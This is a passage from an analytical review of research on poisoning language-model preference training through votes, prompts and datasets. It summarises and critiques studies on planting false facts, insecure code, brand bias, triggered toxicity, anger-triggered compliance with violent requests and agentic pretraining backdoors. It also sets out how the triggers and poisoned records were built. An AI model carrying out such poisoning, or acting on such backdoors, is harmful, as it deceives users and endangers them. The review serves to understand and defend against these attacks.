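The likely explanation is that the coin-flip prompt already contains the false sentence, so the model only has to copy it. In the printed example, the two possible replies begin "Wag is an animal" and "Wag is a popular". Once the model has written "an" instead of "a", the remaining words are nearly certain, so training can barely raise their probability and mostly affects the choice between "an" and "a". When the model is later asked "What is Wag?", it has no sentence to copy and must produce the detail about the jungle itself, which the votes have hardly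 trained it to do. When an attacker edits the dataset instead, the false answer follows a plain question, so the model has to learn every unexpected word in it.

Insecure code was the exception. The attacker asked the model for a short program that contacts a cryptocurrency exchange, and told it to flip a coin to decide whether the program should skip checking that the server is real. Without that check, someone who controls the network can impersonate the exchange and read or alter the traffic. The attacker then upvoted the unsafe programs. Before training, the model chose the unsafe option 0 to 3% of the time. After training, unsafe code appeared in 60% of the model's answers, according to the revised paper.

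The difference makes sense if the learning is concentrated on a single choice. The unsafe program differs from the safe one by one setting in one line, and the model can already write both. When a later user asks for a similar program, the model has to choose that setting again, even without a coin flip. A user with only prompts and votes may therefore find it easier to influence a choice the model regularly makes than to add a fact it would otherwise never mention.

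The size of this effect is uncertain because the two versions of the paper report different mixes of data for the code experiment. The 2025 version reports 53% on the multiple-choice test after training on 5,000 records, of which 2,000 (40%) were poisoned. However, it also concludes that a few hundred poisoned records are enough, and one of its figure captions states that all experiments used 2,000 records with 10% poisoned. The rise from 53% to 60% between versions therefore did not come from repeating the same experiment.

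The abstract of the revised version also overstates the DPO results. Hilel and colleagues write that the effects persist under both KTO and DPO, and infer that the vulnerability does not depend on the loss function. But the model trained with DPO gave the attacker's answer on only 11% of multiple-choice questions and in 5% of open-ended answers. If the starting rate was again 5%, DPO raised the multiple-choice rate by 6 percentage points, while KTO raised it by up to 60. On these figures, KTO is far easier to poison this way. The difference could come from the method or from its settings, such as the learning rate, and one comparison isn't enough to tell which.

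Training a reward model on the votes and then running PPO would probably make the attack on facts even harder, because a model that normally describes Wag as an app would almost never write the jungle sentence in reply to an ordinary question. This step might hinder the insecure-code attack less, because models do occasionally write insecure code unprompted.

### How real the votes were

The experiment used simulated feedback logs, with no votes cast through a chat window. The ordinary feedback came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers that stood in for honest users. Zephyr-7B had already trained on it, so this data was unlikely to change the model much or counteract the poison. Hilel and colleagues specify that the model writes every answer in the poisoned records and the attacker chooses only the prompt and the vote. The appendix, however, describes a script that builds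 the training set by taking questions and prepared sentences from files and attaching the labels.

This shortcut probably matters little for the coin flip. The prompt contains the wording of the jungle sentence, so Zephyr would have produced it verbatim on about two-thirds of its tries. The simulation's bigger assumptions are that the company keeps the conversations, trains on the votes much as they stand, and doesn't notice hundreds of nearly identical coin-flip requests. It is unknown whether these assumptions hold at any real company. The experiments were also narrow. The 2025 version covers two invented entities, four headlines and one coding flaw, all in the same 7-billion-parameter model.

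The paper's main contribution holds despite these limits. Earlier attacks on preference data required the attacker to write the answers, or at least to choose between answers that happened to suit them. The coin flip removes that requirement for any sentence short enough to put in a prompt. The multiple-choice results show that votes on such answers can also affect how the model answers questions that don't involve a coin flip.

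### Prompts without votes

Some companies train on their users' prompts but not their votes. A year before *LLM Hypnosis*, *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined an attack on this kind of training. The attacker supplies some of the prompts for the PPO stage of RLHF but cannot choose the answers or set the reward model's scores.

The attack depends on existing errors in the reward model. Suppose a reward model scores courtesy mainly by the absence of rude words. A cold reply without rude words might then score 0.95, while the policy's replies average 0.80 (invented numbers). Because the score is higher than expected, PPO makes the cold reply more probable. Someone who knew about this flaw could send many prompts that contain "marmalade" and tend to produce such replies. Training would then make the policy's replies colder when a prompt contains "marmalade",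 even though no one had voted for coldness or tampered with the reward model.

Rando and Tramèr's attacker creates an error in the reward model by mislabelling data, whereas Chen and colleagues' attacker has to find an existing error and then get the policy to encounter it whenever a certain word appears. Chen and colleagues used a politician's name as the trigger, aiming to make the model's answers toxic (insulting or hateful) when someone mentioned it.

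Adding the name to randomly chosen prompts tends to fail. The name by itself generally lowered the reward, so training would discourage whatever the model wrote after it. Chen and colleagues therefore devised two ways to find better prompts. Because the attacker can't see the company's models, both methods use public substitutes. GPT-2, an old language model, writes the answers, and a classifier of offensive tweets replaces the reward model.

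The selection method runs many existing prompts through GPT-2, with and without the trigger. It keeps a prompt if, with the trigger, GPT-2 gives an answer that a classifier rates as toxic but the stand-in reward model scores highly. The generation method starts with toxic sentences that the reward model scores highly and builds prompts to make a model repeat them. Each prompt combines one of these sentences with a short prefix. Language models readily repeat text from their prompts, and a search program adjusts the prefix to make repetition more likely.

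The researchers mixed these prompts into a set of about 4,000 ordinary ones and trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B with PPO. They then gave it 700 toxic comments from Wikipedia as prompts and used a classifier to score its replies from 0 to 1. Before this training, the model averaged 0.079 without the trigger and 0.074 with it.

| Share of crafted prompts | Selection, no trigger | Selection, trigger | Generation, no trigger | Generation, trigger |
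|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.078 | 0.254 |
| 5% | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.131 | 0.179 |
| 10% | 0.120 | 0.168 | 0.134 | 0.184 |
| 20% | 0.079 | 0.203 | 0.129 | 0.232 |
| 50% | 0.136 | 0.204 | 0.139 | 0.217 |

At a rate of 1%, or about 40 prompts, the generation method produced a model whose toxicity score was 0.078 without the trigger and 0.254 with it, an increase of 227%. The abstract describes the score as "up to two times higher", but it was more than three times as high. The selection method increased toxicity by only 26.5% at the same rate.

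The headline figure is the most favourable in the table. Raising the share of crafted prompts from 1% to 50% lowered the triggered score for the generation method from 0.254 to 0.217. A real effect of the poison should normally hold steady or grow as that share rises, so chance differences between training runs probably account for much of the variation. The percentages exaggerate this variation because they compare each model's triggered score with its own untriggered score. With selected prompts, the triggered score is practically the same at 20% and 50%, but the reported increase is 157% in one case and 50% in the other because the untriggered scores differ.

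The table doesn't include a Llama model that had the same PPO training on clean prompts. Chen and colleagues did make that comparison for three older models from the GPT-Neo family, an open imitation of GPT-3. On one set of everyday dialogues, the largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, had a triggered toxicity of 0.056 after clean training, 0.130 after training with added random prompts that contained the trigger, 0.201 with selected prompts and 0.252 with generated ones. But in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, random prompts led to higher toxicity (0.256) than selected or generated ones (0.235 and 0.199). The attack seems to work in some settings, but its strength is hard to predict.

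The generation method may also have taught the model only to echo its prompt after the trigger. The method rewards the model for repeating a toxic sentence supplied by the user, and the test prompts are toxic comments. A model that only echoed them would score as highly toxic, though it might respond harmlessly to a civil question about the politician. Testing with polite prompts would show whether the model also produces toxic text that isn't in its prompt.

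### The reward model's part

The reward models in these experiments were small public classifiers that detect hate speech, toxic comments or negative sentiment. None had been trained on preference data, and they are probably easier to fool than the reward models that companies use. For instance, a sentiment classifier can give a high score to a hateful remark that is worded cheerfully.

Reward models differ in the errors they make, which is a problem for an attacker who has to practise on a substitute for the real one. When the researchers trained their smallest model against the sentiment classifier, the selected prompts made its triggered answers slightly less toxic. Generated prompts still raised the toxicity score, but only to 17.5%, compared with 15.1% for random prompts.

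Chen and colleagues write in the abstract that such an attack is "potentially inevitable" whatever the reward model. They are more cautious when discussing limitations, where they acknowledge that success depends on how well the reward model detects toxic text, and that a model like ChatGPT might refuse many of the crafted prompts. A refusal contains nothing toxic to reinforce, so the attacker would need to try far more prompts to find useful ones.

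Better reward models still have blind spots, though perhaps different ones. For example, Nie and colleagues found that Meta's predictor of thumbs-up votes favours flattery. If a developer used such a predictor as the reward in reinforcement learning, a user might be able to teach the policy to flatter a particular brand by sending many prompts that mention the brand and invite compliments, though nobody has published a test of this.

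An automatic check can have blind spots too. Guo and colleagues exploited one with poisoned mathematics problems. Like Chen and colleagues' crafted prompts, these problems required no hostile labels.

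## Teaching a bias or a bad habit instead of a secret word

A backdoor with a secret trigger affects only conversations in which someone types the trigger. To influence ordinary users, an attacker has to change the assistant's answers to ordinary prompts. The attacker might teach it a general tendency, such as giving longer answers to everything, or a slant on a named subject, such as praising one brand of cola. The attacker might also teach it a behaviour that appears when people write in some common way, such as when they are angry. Researchers have produced all three kinds of change, mostly with more access than an ordinary user has.

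### Longer answers to everything

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model wordier. Companies usually charge for language models by the token, so longer answers cost more. The attacker could change the data only by flipping labels, as a hired annotator can, but could also see the whole dataset and score it with a clean reward model, which an annotator can't do.

The dataset was a public collection of about 330,000 comparisons, in which annotators had marked the less harmful of two answers. Flipping labels carelessly would teach the reward model to favour harmful answers as well as long ones, and safety tests might reveal that. The researchers therefore chose pairs in three steps:

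1. They kept only pairs in which the rejected answer was the longer one.
2. They scored both answers with the clean reward model and kept the pairs with the smallest gap between the scores, up to 25% of the dataset.
3. From these they took the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset, and flipped their labels.

The second step is the one that protects measured safety. Flipping a label changes the reward model's loss on that pair by exactly the gap between the two scores:

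$$\big|-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)+\log\sigma(r_l-r_w)\big| = |r_w-r_l|$$

Flipping the label changed the loss by 1 for the courteous and curt answers, which scored 2 and 1. When the scores are nearly equal, the reward model rates both answers about equally safe, as it might with a short refusal and a long one. Flipping the label on such a pair teaches the model much more about length than about harm.

Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with PPO on the poisoned data. An external classifier judged harmfulness.

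| Labels flipped | Average length in tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| 5%, chosen at random after step 1 | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| 5%, chosen in all three steps | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |
| 5%, without step 2 | 116.1 | 82.4% | 16.7% |

The filter limited the damage to safety but did not prevent it, since the share of harmful answers still rose by a third. Other measures would have reassured a developer, because the clean reward model scored the poisoned model's answers slightly higher than the original ones, and GPT-4 rated them more helpful on 17.8% of questions and less helpful on 11.6%. In one sample, a refusal to explain how to hotwire a car grew from 88 tokens to 136, mostly by repeating that hotwiring is illegal.

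Poisoning changed the reward model only slightly. The clean model scored the longer answer higher in 41.5% of test pairs and the poisoned one did so in 50.2%, so the attack only removed a mild preference for shorter answers. The policy's answers still became about a third longer. The attack required flipping at least 3% of the labels and failed at 1%. The same method also taught the model to use exclamation marks, and their frequency in its answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

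Some bad habits can develop with little help from an attacker. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that standard RLHF can magnify small quirks in honest preference data into preferences that people don't share. The GPT-4o update showed that honest users already create pressure toward flattery, and a hostile voter who rewards it would add to that pressure.

### Praise for a named subject

*Best-of-Venom* tests an attack intended to make a model mention a particular subject and describe it positively or negatively. The six targets were Coca Cola, Shell, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Antifa. The attacker can edit a public dataset that developers download, and adds complete records to it. A language model wrote the answers in these records by rewriting good existing answers to mention the target.

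Suppose the attacker wants praise for Coca Cola. The added records then contain three kinds of comparison:

- praise for Coca Cola beats an answer that the original raters had rejected;
- praise for Coca Cola beats criticism of it;
- the originally rejected answer beats criticism of Coca Cola.

When the researchers left out the comparisons that include criticism, the reward model learned to give high scores to any mention of the target. On average, it scored an answer with the wrong slant above a good ordinary answer at least 98% of the time.

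The researchers added 2,000 poisoned records to about 44,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data (4.6%) and 3,500 to about 349,000 from Reddit (1%). They also put the slanted answers into the SFT data. On the Anthropic data, poisoned reward models preferred the attacker's positive answers to the original good ones in 95.2% of pairs, compared with 30.5% for a clean model. For negative answers, the poisoned models did so in 80.4% of pairs and the clean model in 13.9%. On the Reddit data, the poisoned models preferred the attacker's answers in 91.2% of pairs for positive answers and 88.5% for negative ones, but the clean model already preferred them about two-thirds of the time, so less of that preference was due to the poisoning. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed on either dataset.

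The reward model's new bias was not very specific to one brand. After training on praise for Coca Cola in the Anthropic data, the model scored the praising answer higher in 97.0% of pairs. When the researchers replaced the name with Pepsi, it still did so in 86.4%, so an attack meant to promote one company might also promote its rival.

The researchers trained the policy with three rounds of rejection sampling, using 32 answers to each prompt. This can amplify a rare behaviour quickly. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of a model's answers praise a drink and the reward model always picks such an answer when there is one. The chance that at least one of the 32 answers praises the drink, and so gets picked, is $1-0.95^{32}$, or 81%. If only 1% of answers praise it, the chance is 28%. The table shows how often the model mentioned the target with the intended slant.

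| Target and slant | Dataset | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coca Cola, positive | Anthropic | 7.9% | 55.5% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| Coca Cola, negative | Anthropic | 0.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Coca Cola, positive | Reddit | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Shell, positive | Reddit | 31.1% | 84.6% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Shell, negative | Reddit | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

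*Best-of-Venom* counts an attack as successful if the share of responses containing the wanted mention kept rising and reached at least 10%. By that standard, 11 of the 12 attempts at praise and 7 of the 12 attempts at criticism succeeded. The starting share explains much of the difference. Every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned model already produced the wanted mention more than 5.3% of the time, and the models usually started out with fewer critical mentions than favourable ones.

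The most successful attacks would also be the easiest to notice. If an assistant praised Coca Cola in 99.9% of its answers, including those about unrelated subjects, testers would quickly notice. An attacker would do better to make the praise appear only when someone asks about drinks. *Best-of-Venom* suggests that more targeted examples might achieve this, but does not test it.

Attackers can also bias a model through training data other than votes. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) uses 25 poisoned training answers, 0.25% of the data, to plant advertisements for an invented organization. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies how text in pretraining data can make a model favour one named entity over a rival.

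### The effect of poisoning rate and model size

PoisonBench, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues, tests two kinds of attack on 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. One is the brand-mention attack described earlier, in which the prompt ends with "What do you think?" and the attacker, with a dataset editor's access, rewrites the preferred answers. The other makes a model worse in one respect when the same sentence appears. The dataset for this attack rates each answer separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The researchers looked for pairs of answers that were similar in overall quality but far apart on one of these ratings, and relabelled the answer with the lower rating as the preferred one. They poisoned 5% of the data in this way. An annotator could flip those labels, but would need everyone else's ratings to choose which ones to flip.

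The trigger lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, and instruction-following by 15 to 48. Clean models scored between about 40 and 74. Truthfulness fell by only 2 to 20 points and honesty by 0.2 to 12. Fu and colleagues conclude that honesty and truthfulness are more resilient, but their printed examples suggest another explanation. In the honesty example, a user asks for a summary of a *hypothetical* book, and the supposedly dishonest answer makes one up. In the truthfulness example, the user asks for an implausible answer and gets one. Training a model to prefer such answers teaches it to follow odd instructions, so there is little reason to expect it to start lying.

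For the brand attack, the researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and found a nearly log-linear effect, meaning that each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency of mentions by roughly the same factor. For Tesla in Llama 3 8B, the fitted line is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poisoning rate as a fraction. Each percentage point multiplies the mentions by about 4.2. The formula gives 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% at a rate of 1% and 4.5% at 3%, close to the increase of 5.6 percentage points that the main experiment measured.

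The formula predicts that small amounts of poison have little effect, although Fu and colleagues take the pattern to mean that even a minimal amount can have a large one. A poisoning rate of 0.1% would raise Tesla mentions by only about 15% from a tiny base. The pattern also cannot continue indefinitely, because the fitted line for Donald Trump in the same model predicts mentions in 189% of answers at a rate of 3%.

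Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the trigger raised brand and political mentions by an average of 8 percentage points in the smallest model, 31 in the 7-billion-parameter model, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. But in Llama 2, the average increase fell from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion.

The attack did not require praise, but it often produced some. A classifier rated 68% of the poisoned Llama 3 8B's answers that mentioned Starbucks as positive and fewer than 5% as negative.

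### Habits set off by how people write

People often type "What do you think?", so they could activate that backdoor without knowing it exists. But common phrases seem to make weaker triggers. In Llama 3 8B, "What do you think?" raised Tesla mentions by 5.6 points and "please" by 6.7, while "take a nap" raised them by 84.5. Fu and colleagues observe that triggers which don't fit the surrounding text tend to work best. This is probably because honest records also contain "please" with ordinary answers, which contradict the poisoned records, while only the attacker's questions end with "take a nap".

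Wang and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to lengthen only the answers to questions containing "How". Those answers grew from 65 to 81 tokens on average, but answers to other questions also grew, from 62 to 71.

Using a date as the trigger would affect even more people. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues added the current year to every prompt and poisoned only those marked 2024 or 2025. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for prompts marked 2020 to 2023 and about 27 for the two poisoned years. It stayed low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), neither of which had appeared in training. The model had apparently learned something like a rule to be less helpful from 2024 onwards.

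In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used anger as the trigger for a backdoor. They wanted a model to comply with violent requests from users who sound angry, and chose anger because an angry person who asks for help with violence may be especially likely to act on the answer. Such a person would set off the backdoor without knowing about it.

The attacker can do whatever a hired annotator can. The attack is difficult because people express anger in countless ways and the attacker can use only a few hundred examples. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 4,700 angry remarks about sport, work, politics and other subjects. They used a language model to turn each remark into a list of numbers, reduced each list to the 10 dimensions along which the remarks varied most, and grouped similar remarks. They used the most typical remark from each group as a trigger. At a poisoning rate of 1%,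 they used 100 remarks about four times each.

The experiments used several small models, trained with SFT and DPO on Anthropic's data, and compared the attack with the fixed trigger "SUDO" and with the same number of angry remarks picked at random. The table gives the share of violent requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered harmfully.

| Trigger used in training | 1% poison, familiar triggers | 1% poison, new angry remarks | 10% poison, familiar triggers | 10% poison, new angry remarks |
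|---|---|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 71.0% | 47.8% | 87.4% | 51.2% |
| Random angry remarks | 66.6% | 62.4% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| Typical angry remarks (GREAT) | 69.3% | 71.7% | 86.1% | 85.6% |

The methods did about equally well with familiar triggers. With new remarks, the success rate of Dutta and colleagues' method barely changed, and with 10% of the data poisoned it reached 86.9% even for remarks about subjects that weren't in the training data. A similar attack using fear instead of anger also worked with new wording. With PPO, their method worked slightly less well but still did much better than "SUDO" on new remarks.

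The model trained on "SUDO" wasn't trained to react to anger, so it is the closest thing in the table to a control. It still complied with about half of the angry requests, which suggests that these models were already poor at refusing violent requests. The new attack raised compliance over this control by about 24 percentage points at a rate of 1% and 34 at 10%.

It is also unclear how much the behaviour depends on anger. The researchers checked for side effects using 50 violent requests without a trigger and 150 harmless prompts. The poisoned Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 24–28% of the 200 prompts. A model could reach that figure by complying with nearly every calm violent request, so the combined rate doesn't show that calm users still get a refusal.

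Dialect can also act as a trigger without users intending it. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Mistral 7B's answers to text in African American Vernacular English became sharply more toxic as the poisoning rate rose, while a small Qwen model changed markedly only at the highest rate, 1.31%. Such an attack could harm one group of users while tests written in standard English show nothing wrong.

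### What an unprivileged user could reproduce

A user who can only write prompts and vote could most easily imitate the attack on length, by always voting for the longer answer. Because they couldn't access the dataset, their attack would resemble the random version, which had a smaller effect and did more damage to safety. It would also take many users. If honest raters prefer the longer answer half the time, half of the malicious votes would match theirs and change nothing, so a group would have to cast about 10% of all votes to reverse 5% of the labels.

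Teaching a model a bias is harder than teaching it a secret word. A user can ask for praise of Coca Cola and upvote the answer, then ask for criticism and downvote it, which roughly imitates two of the three comparisons in *Best-of-Venom*. But these prompts explicitly ask for praise or criticism, whereas the researchers used ordinary questions. The user also can't add biased answers to the SFT data unless the developer reuses upvoted answers there. If the model seldom mentions the brand unprompted, a reward model biased toward the brand will have few favorable mentions to reward.

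The attack is more likely to work on questions that already call for a brand, such as which printer to buy. The model has to name a brand, several are plausible, and a malicious user can vote for the preferred one whenever it appears. This resembles the insecure-code attack with prompts and votes, which worked much better than planting invented facts. Nobody has published a test of it with brands.

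An unprivileged user could probably not reproduce the attack on violent requests. A well-trained assistant would refuse most of them, and a refusal gives the attacker no harmful answer to upvote. A milder version might work, such as rewarding curt replies to angry customers, because the assistant will sometimes be curt anyway. The attacker would still have to outvote real angry customers, who would presumably downvote those replies.

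### When thousands of sincere users vote the same way

Suppose a political group asks its members to discuss taxes with an assistant and upvote every answer that favors the group's views. Each member has one account and sincerely prefers those answers. If a company trains on the votes, its model will favor the same views, and the company has to decide whether the group attacked it or told it what users want.

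The earlier definition of feedback poisoning, feedback that is meant to change a model's parameters and does change them, would include this campaign. Read literally, it would also include a user who marks an error to help make the next version more accurate, which is the intended use of the feedback button. Intent to change the model therefore isn't enough to distinguish poisoning from legitimate feedback.

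Nor can the mathematics. In research on algorithmic collective action, people coordinate changes to their data to steer a company's model. If a group supplies a share $\alpha$ of the data, the company trains on the mixture

$$P = \alpha P^{*} + (1-\alpha)P_0$$

where $P_0$ is the ordinary data and $P^{*}$ is what the group submits. Data poisoning can be written in exactly the same way. But *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives sympathetic examples, such as strategies to win more exposure for under-represented musicians on streaming services or to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) presents such action as a complement to regulation and to companies' own design choices.

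A more promising test is whether raters report their preferences honestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. Ordinary averaging is not strategyproof. If three users want answers of 100, 100 and 160 words, and the developer aims for the average, 120, the third user can get exactly 160 by claiming to want 280. Campaign members who mark good answers as bad because the answers come from the other side are also misreporting their preferences, and it seems fair to call that poisoning. Members who upvote only what they really prefer are reporting honestly.

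Their votes can still mislead the developer. The same paper assumes that the raters represent the population whose preferences the model should serve, and an organized group can break that assumption even if all its members vote honestly. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 ordinary users split evenly between two answers about taxes, and 500 campaigners then vote for the first. The first answer now leads by 1,000 votes to 500, which is a score gap of $\log 2$ in the Bradley–Terry model. With $\beta=0.5$, the ideal policy raises the odds of the first answer by a factor of $2^{1/0.5}=4$, so a model that gave the two answers equally often would now give the first one 80% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is 1,024, and the second answer almost never appears.

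The sincere campaign is therefore best described as a biased sample of real preferences, and it calls for a different response than an attack does. A developer should discard votes from fake accounts or from people who lie about what they prefer, but has no good reason to discard the campaigners' opinions. It can instead weight those opinions by the campaigners' share of all users. To estimate that weight, it could show the same pairs of answers to a random sample of users who did not volunteer. If these users also favour the first answer two to one, the campaign has only made a common preference visible.

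This remedy suits matters of taste and perhaps of political tone, but not questions of fact, because a representative majority can be sincerely wrong about them. A company may also decide that its assistant should treat political questions even-handedly whatever most users prefer. In that case, votes about political slant should not influence training, whether they were organized or not.

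## How much poisoned feedback an attack needs

Published attacks on preference training have used from about 40 to more than 16,000 poisoned records. For each main experiment, the table gives one or two settings in which the attack had an effect. Fewer poisoned records might also have worked.

| Experiment | Attacker's access | Training method | Goal | Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples | The rate is a share of |
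|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Hired annotator | SFT and PPO | Comply with any harmful request after a trigger | 5% | 2,100 | Harmlessness comparisons |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Prompts and labels, plus the full dataset and a copy of the model | DPO | The same | 0.5% | 210 | Harmlessness comparisons |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Hired annotator | DPO | The same | 2% | 850 | Harmlessness comparisons |
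| Sanderson and colleagues | Hired annotator who also writes SFT answers | SFT and PPO | The same | 5% and 0.5% | 2,100 and 23 | Harmlessness comparisons and SFT refusals |
| Wang and colleagues | Labels, plus a view of the full dataset | PPO | Longer answers to everything | 5% | 16,500 | Safety comparisons |
| *Best-of-Venom* | Dataset editor | SFT and rejection sampling | Praise or criticism of a named subject | 4.6% | 2,000 | Helpfulness comparisons |
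| Hillel and colleagues | Unprivileged user (simulated) | KTO | Prefer a false headline to an ordinary statement | 1% | 100 | All ratings |
| Hillel and colleagues | Unprivileged user (simulated) | KTO | State an invented fact in open answers (16% success) | 50% | 5,000 | All ratings |
| Chen and colleagues | Prompts only | PPO | Toxic answers after a politician's name | 1% | 40 | PPO prompts |

Poisoning rates are a poor way to rank these attacks because they are shares of different totals. Rando and Tramèr's 5%, or 2,100 records, is a share of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons alone. Anthropic also released about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, and if a developer trained on both sets, those 2,100 records would make up about 2.5% of the data. The percentage would be lower still at a commercial assistant, where most ratings probably concern ordinary questions.

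Hillel and colleagues do count all the ratings in a training run. But none of the honest ratings were about the attacker's subject, so the attacker supplied every rating on that subject.

A count of poisoned records doesn't show whether an attack would need more of them in a larger dataset. If the attack needs a fixed share of the data, it gets harder as a service collects more ratings, but if it needs a fixed number of records, a service with a hundred times as many users is no safer.

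### Evidence for a fixed number

The strongest evidence that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples comes from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

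In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The researchers then resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on so far, and hardly at all on how much clean text came between them.

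Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to feedback poisoning, although they used example answers (SFT) and no ratings. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Enlarging the training set from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They fitted this formula to the results:

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

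Here $n$ is the size of the training set and $k$ is the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for 80% success, whether the set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

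This is partly because training adjusts the model after each small batch of examples (32 at a time for Llama). A poisoned example has the same weight within its batch however large the whole dataset is. Adding clean examples leads to more adjustments, but these weaken the backdoor only if they push against it.

In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues always included exactly as many refusals of ordinary harmful requests as poisoned examples, and enlarged the dataset with harmless instructions. The experiment therefore shows that adding harmless conversations doesn't weaken a jailbreak backdoor much, but it doesn't show whether adding 100,000 refusals would. In practice, the amount of safety data a developer uses doesn't depend on how many poisoned examples an attacker contributes.

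The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on the training settings. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, cutting the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

Hillel and colleagues found a similar pattern with votes. After training on 100 poisoned votes and 10,000 ordinary ratings, their model preferred the false headline on 73% of two-choice questions, compared with 34% without any poisoned votes. With 200 poisoned votes and 1,800 ordinary ratings, it preferred the false headline on 80.7%. Halving the number of poisoned votes and cutting their share of the data from 10% to about 1% therefore lowered that rate by less than 8 percentage points.

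They suggest that the poisoned votes all push the model in one direction, while ratings on other subjects push in unrelated directions and cancel little of the effect.

A hundred poisoned votes changed which of two statements the model preferred, but even 2,000 in a set of 5,000 records did not change its answers to open questions about invented facts and news. The number of votes an attack needs therefore depends heavily on the attacker's goal, even if it doesn't grow with the dataset.

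### Evidence that the share matters

Rando and Tramèr came to the opposite conclusion about PPO, because two passes at 3% poison gave a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, even though the two passes trained the policy on more triggered prompts in total. This test is indirect because the second pass repeated the same prompts, and a repeated example probably has less effect than a new one. A direct test would keep the poisoned records the same and vary the amount of clean data.

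Still, the share of poisoned feedback probably matters in their setting, because almost every clean example in their harmlessness data counteracted the backdoor, whereas most of the clean data in the Llama experiment was harmless instructions.

Even in pretraining, 250 documents are often too few. Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that issue commands on a user's computer. Their poisoned documents presented it as fact that a trigger calls for a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The two triggers were a rare string of characters and any file path containing a particular company's name.

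After pretraining, every model went through SFT, DPO and GRPO on clean data. The researchers then gave the agent each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once.

| Poisoned documents | Share of pretraining data | Success after all training |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.00005% to 0.0003% | 0% in all five runs |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% to 0.003% | 0%, 0%, 0.1% and 1.4% |
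| 50,000 | 0.01% to 0.07% | 0.6%, 0.8% and 20.8% |
| About 500,000 (largest model, average of three runs) | 0.1% | 10.5% with the rare string, 92.7% with the file path |

Hu and colleagues stress that the attack did not disappear at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, where it scored 1.4%. But the attacker was allowed 32 tries at each prompt to reach that score. In single tries, the agent issued the command 0.07% of the time, or about once in 1,400.

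These results don't establish that the poisoned share determines whether an attack succeeds either. Among the three runs with 50,000 documents, the model with the highest poisoning rate (0.07%) had the lowest success rate (0.6%), though it was also the smallest model. Each figure for a low poisoning rate comes from a single run, and results varied widely by chance between runs. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, success rates in three runs of the largest model with the rare string ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

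The experiment does show that 250 is not a general threshold. Souly and colleagues planted a simple behaviour and measured it during pretraining, before the model had become an assistant. Hu and colleagues planted a more complicated one and measured it after three further stages of clean training. Later training also weakened some of the backdoors in Souly's study. When the team fine-tuned their model that switched to German so that it answered German questions in English, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero.

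### The smallest number of flipped labels

Experiments show what particular attacks achieved, but a better attacker might need less. Several theoretical papers therefore calculate the cost of an ideal attack.

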